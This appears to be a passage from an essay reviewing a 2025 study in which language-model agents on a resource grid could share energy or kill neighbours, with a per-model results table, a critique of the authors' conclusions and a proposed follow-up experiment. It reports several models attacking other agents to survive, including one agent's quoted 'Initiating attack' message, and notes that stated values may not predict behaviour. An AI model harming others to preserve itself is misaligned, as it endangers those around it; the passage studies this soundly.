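Researchers have begun to give AI systems similar choices in simulated worlds. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by eight language models on a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used energy whenever they moved or waited, and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, give some to a neighbour, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

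In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in the "game" | Shared in the "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
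| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials at first and in one of six after the extra sentence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

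Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models have absorbed survival instincts from human writing, and that larger models are more aggressive. The claim about size fits their own results poorly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. The claim about survival instincts is hard to separate from a simpler explanation, which is that stories about two starving strangers often end in violence, and a model trained on such stories may continue the one it seems to be in. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's milder behaviour in the "game" as a sign that its aggression was genuine, but it could equally mean that one sentence was enough to suggest a different story.

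GPT-4o, which gave Thorstad sensible moral reasons for not harming people, attacked in most of the trials that lacked the extra sentence. Its victims were simulated agents, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a model's statements about its values may be a poor guide to its behavior, and so may its politeness. One of the attacking agents, whose model Masumori and Ikegami don't name, sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

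Scarcity seems to matter a lot. In a longer simulation where energy grew back and there was room for up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. It also kept exploring after it had plenty of energy, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed near its food. Exploring evidently didn't stop GPT-4o from killing, though moving around a grid is a very limited form of curiosity.

None of this tests whether wanting knowledge leads agents to spare others, because the agents lost no useful knowledge when they killed a neighbour. The complexity-preservation essay proposes looking for a preference for complexity in AI models, and a simulation could do that. It could reward agents for learning to predict their surroundings, place them among creatures that keep developing new behaviour, and let them choose between watching a creature, recording it and taking its energy. Researchers could then vary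 how much the recordings capture and how valuable the energy is. If the agents valued living creatures as sources of knowledge, they would spare them even when the energy was fairly valuable, and stop sparing them as the recordings improved.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how a superintelligence would treat others. Masumori and Ikegami used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. Their agents could see only two squares in each direction and keep notes from only the last three steps. A superintelligence could archive its neighbours, simulate them, confine them to a reserve or take their planet apart, none of which the agents on the grid could do.
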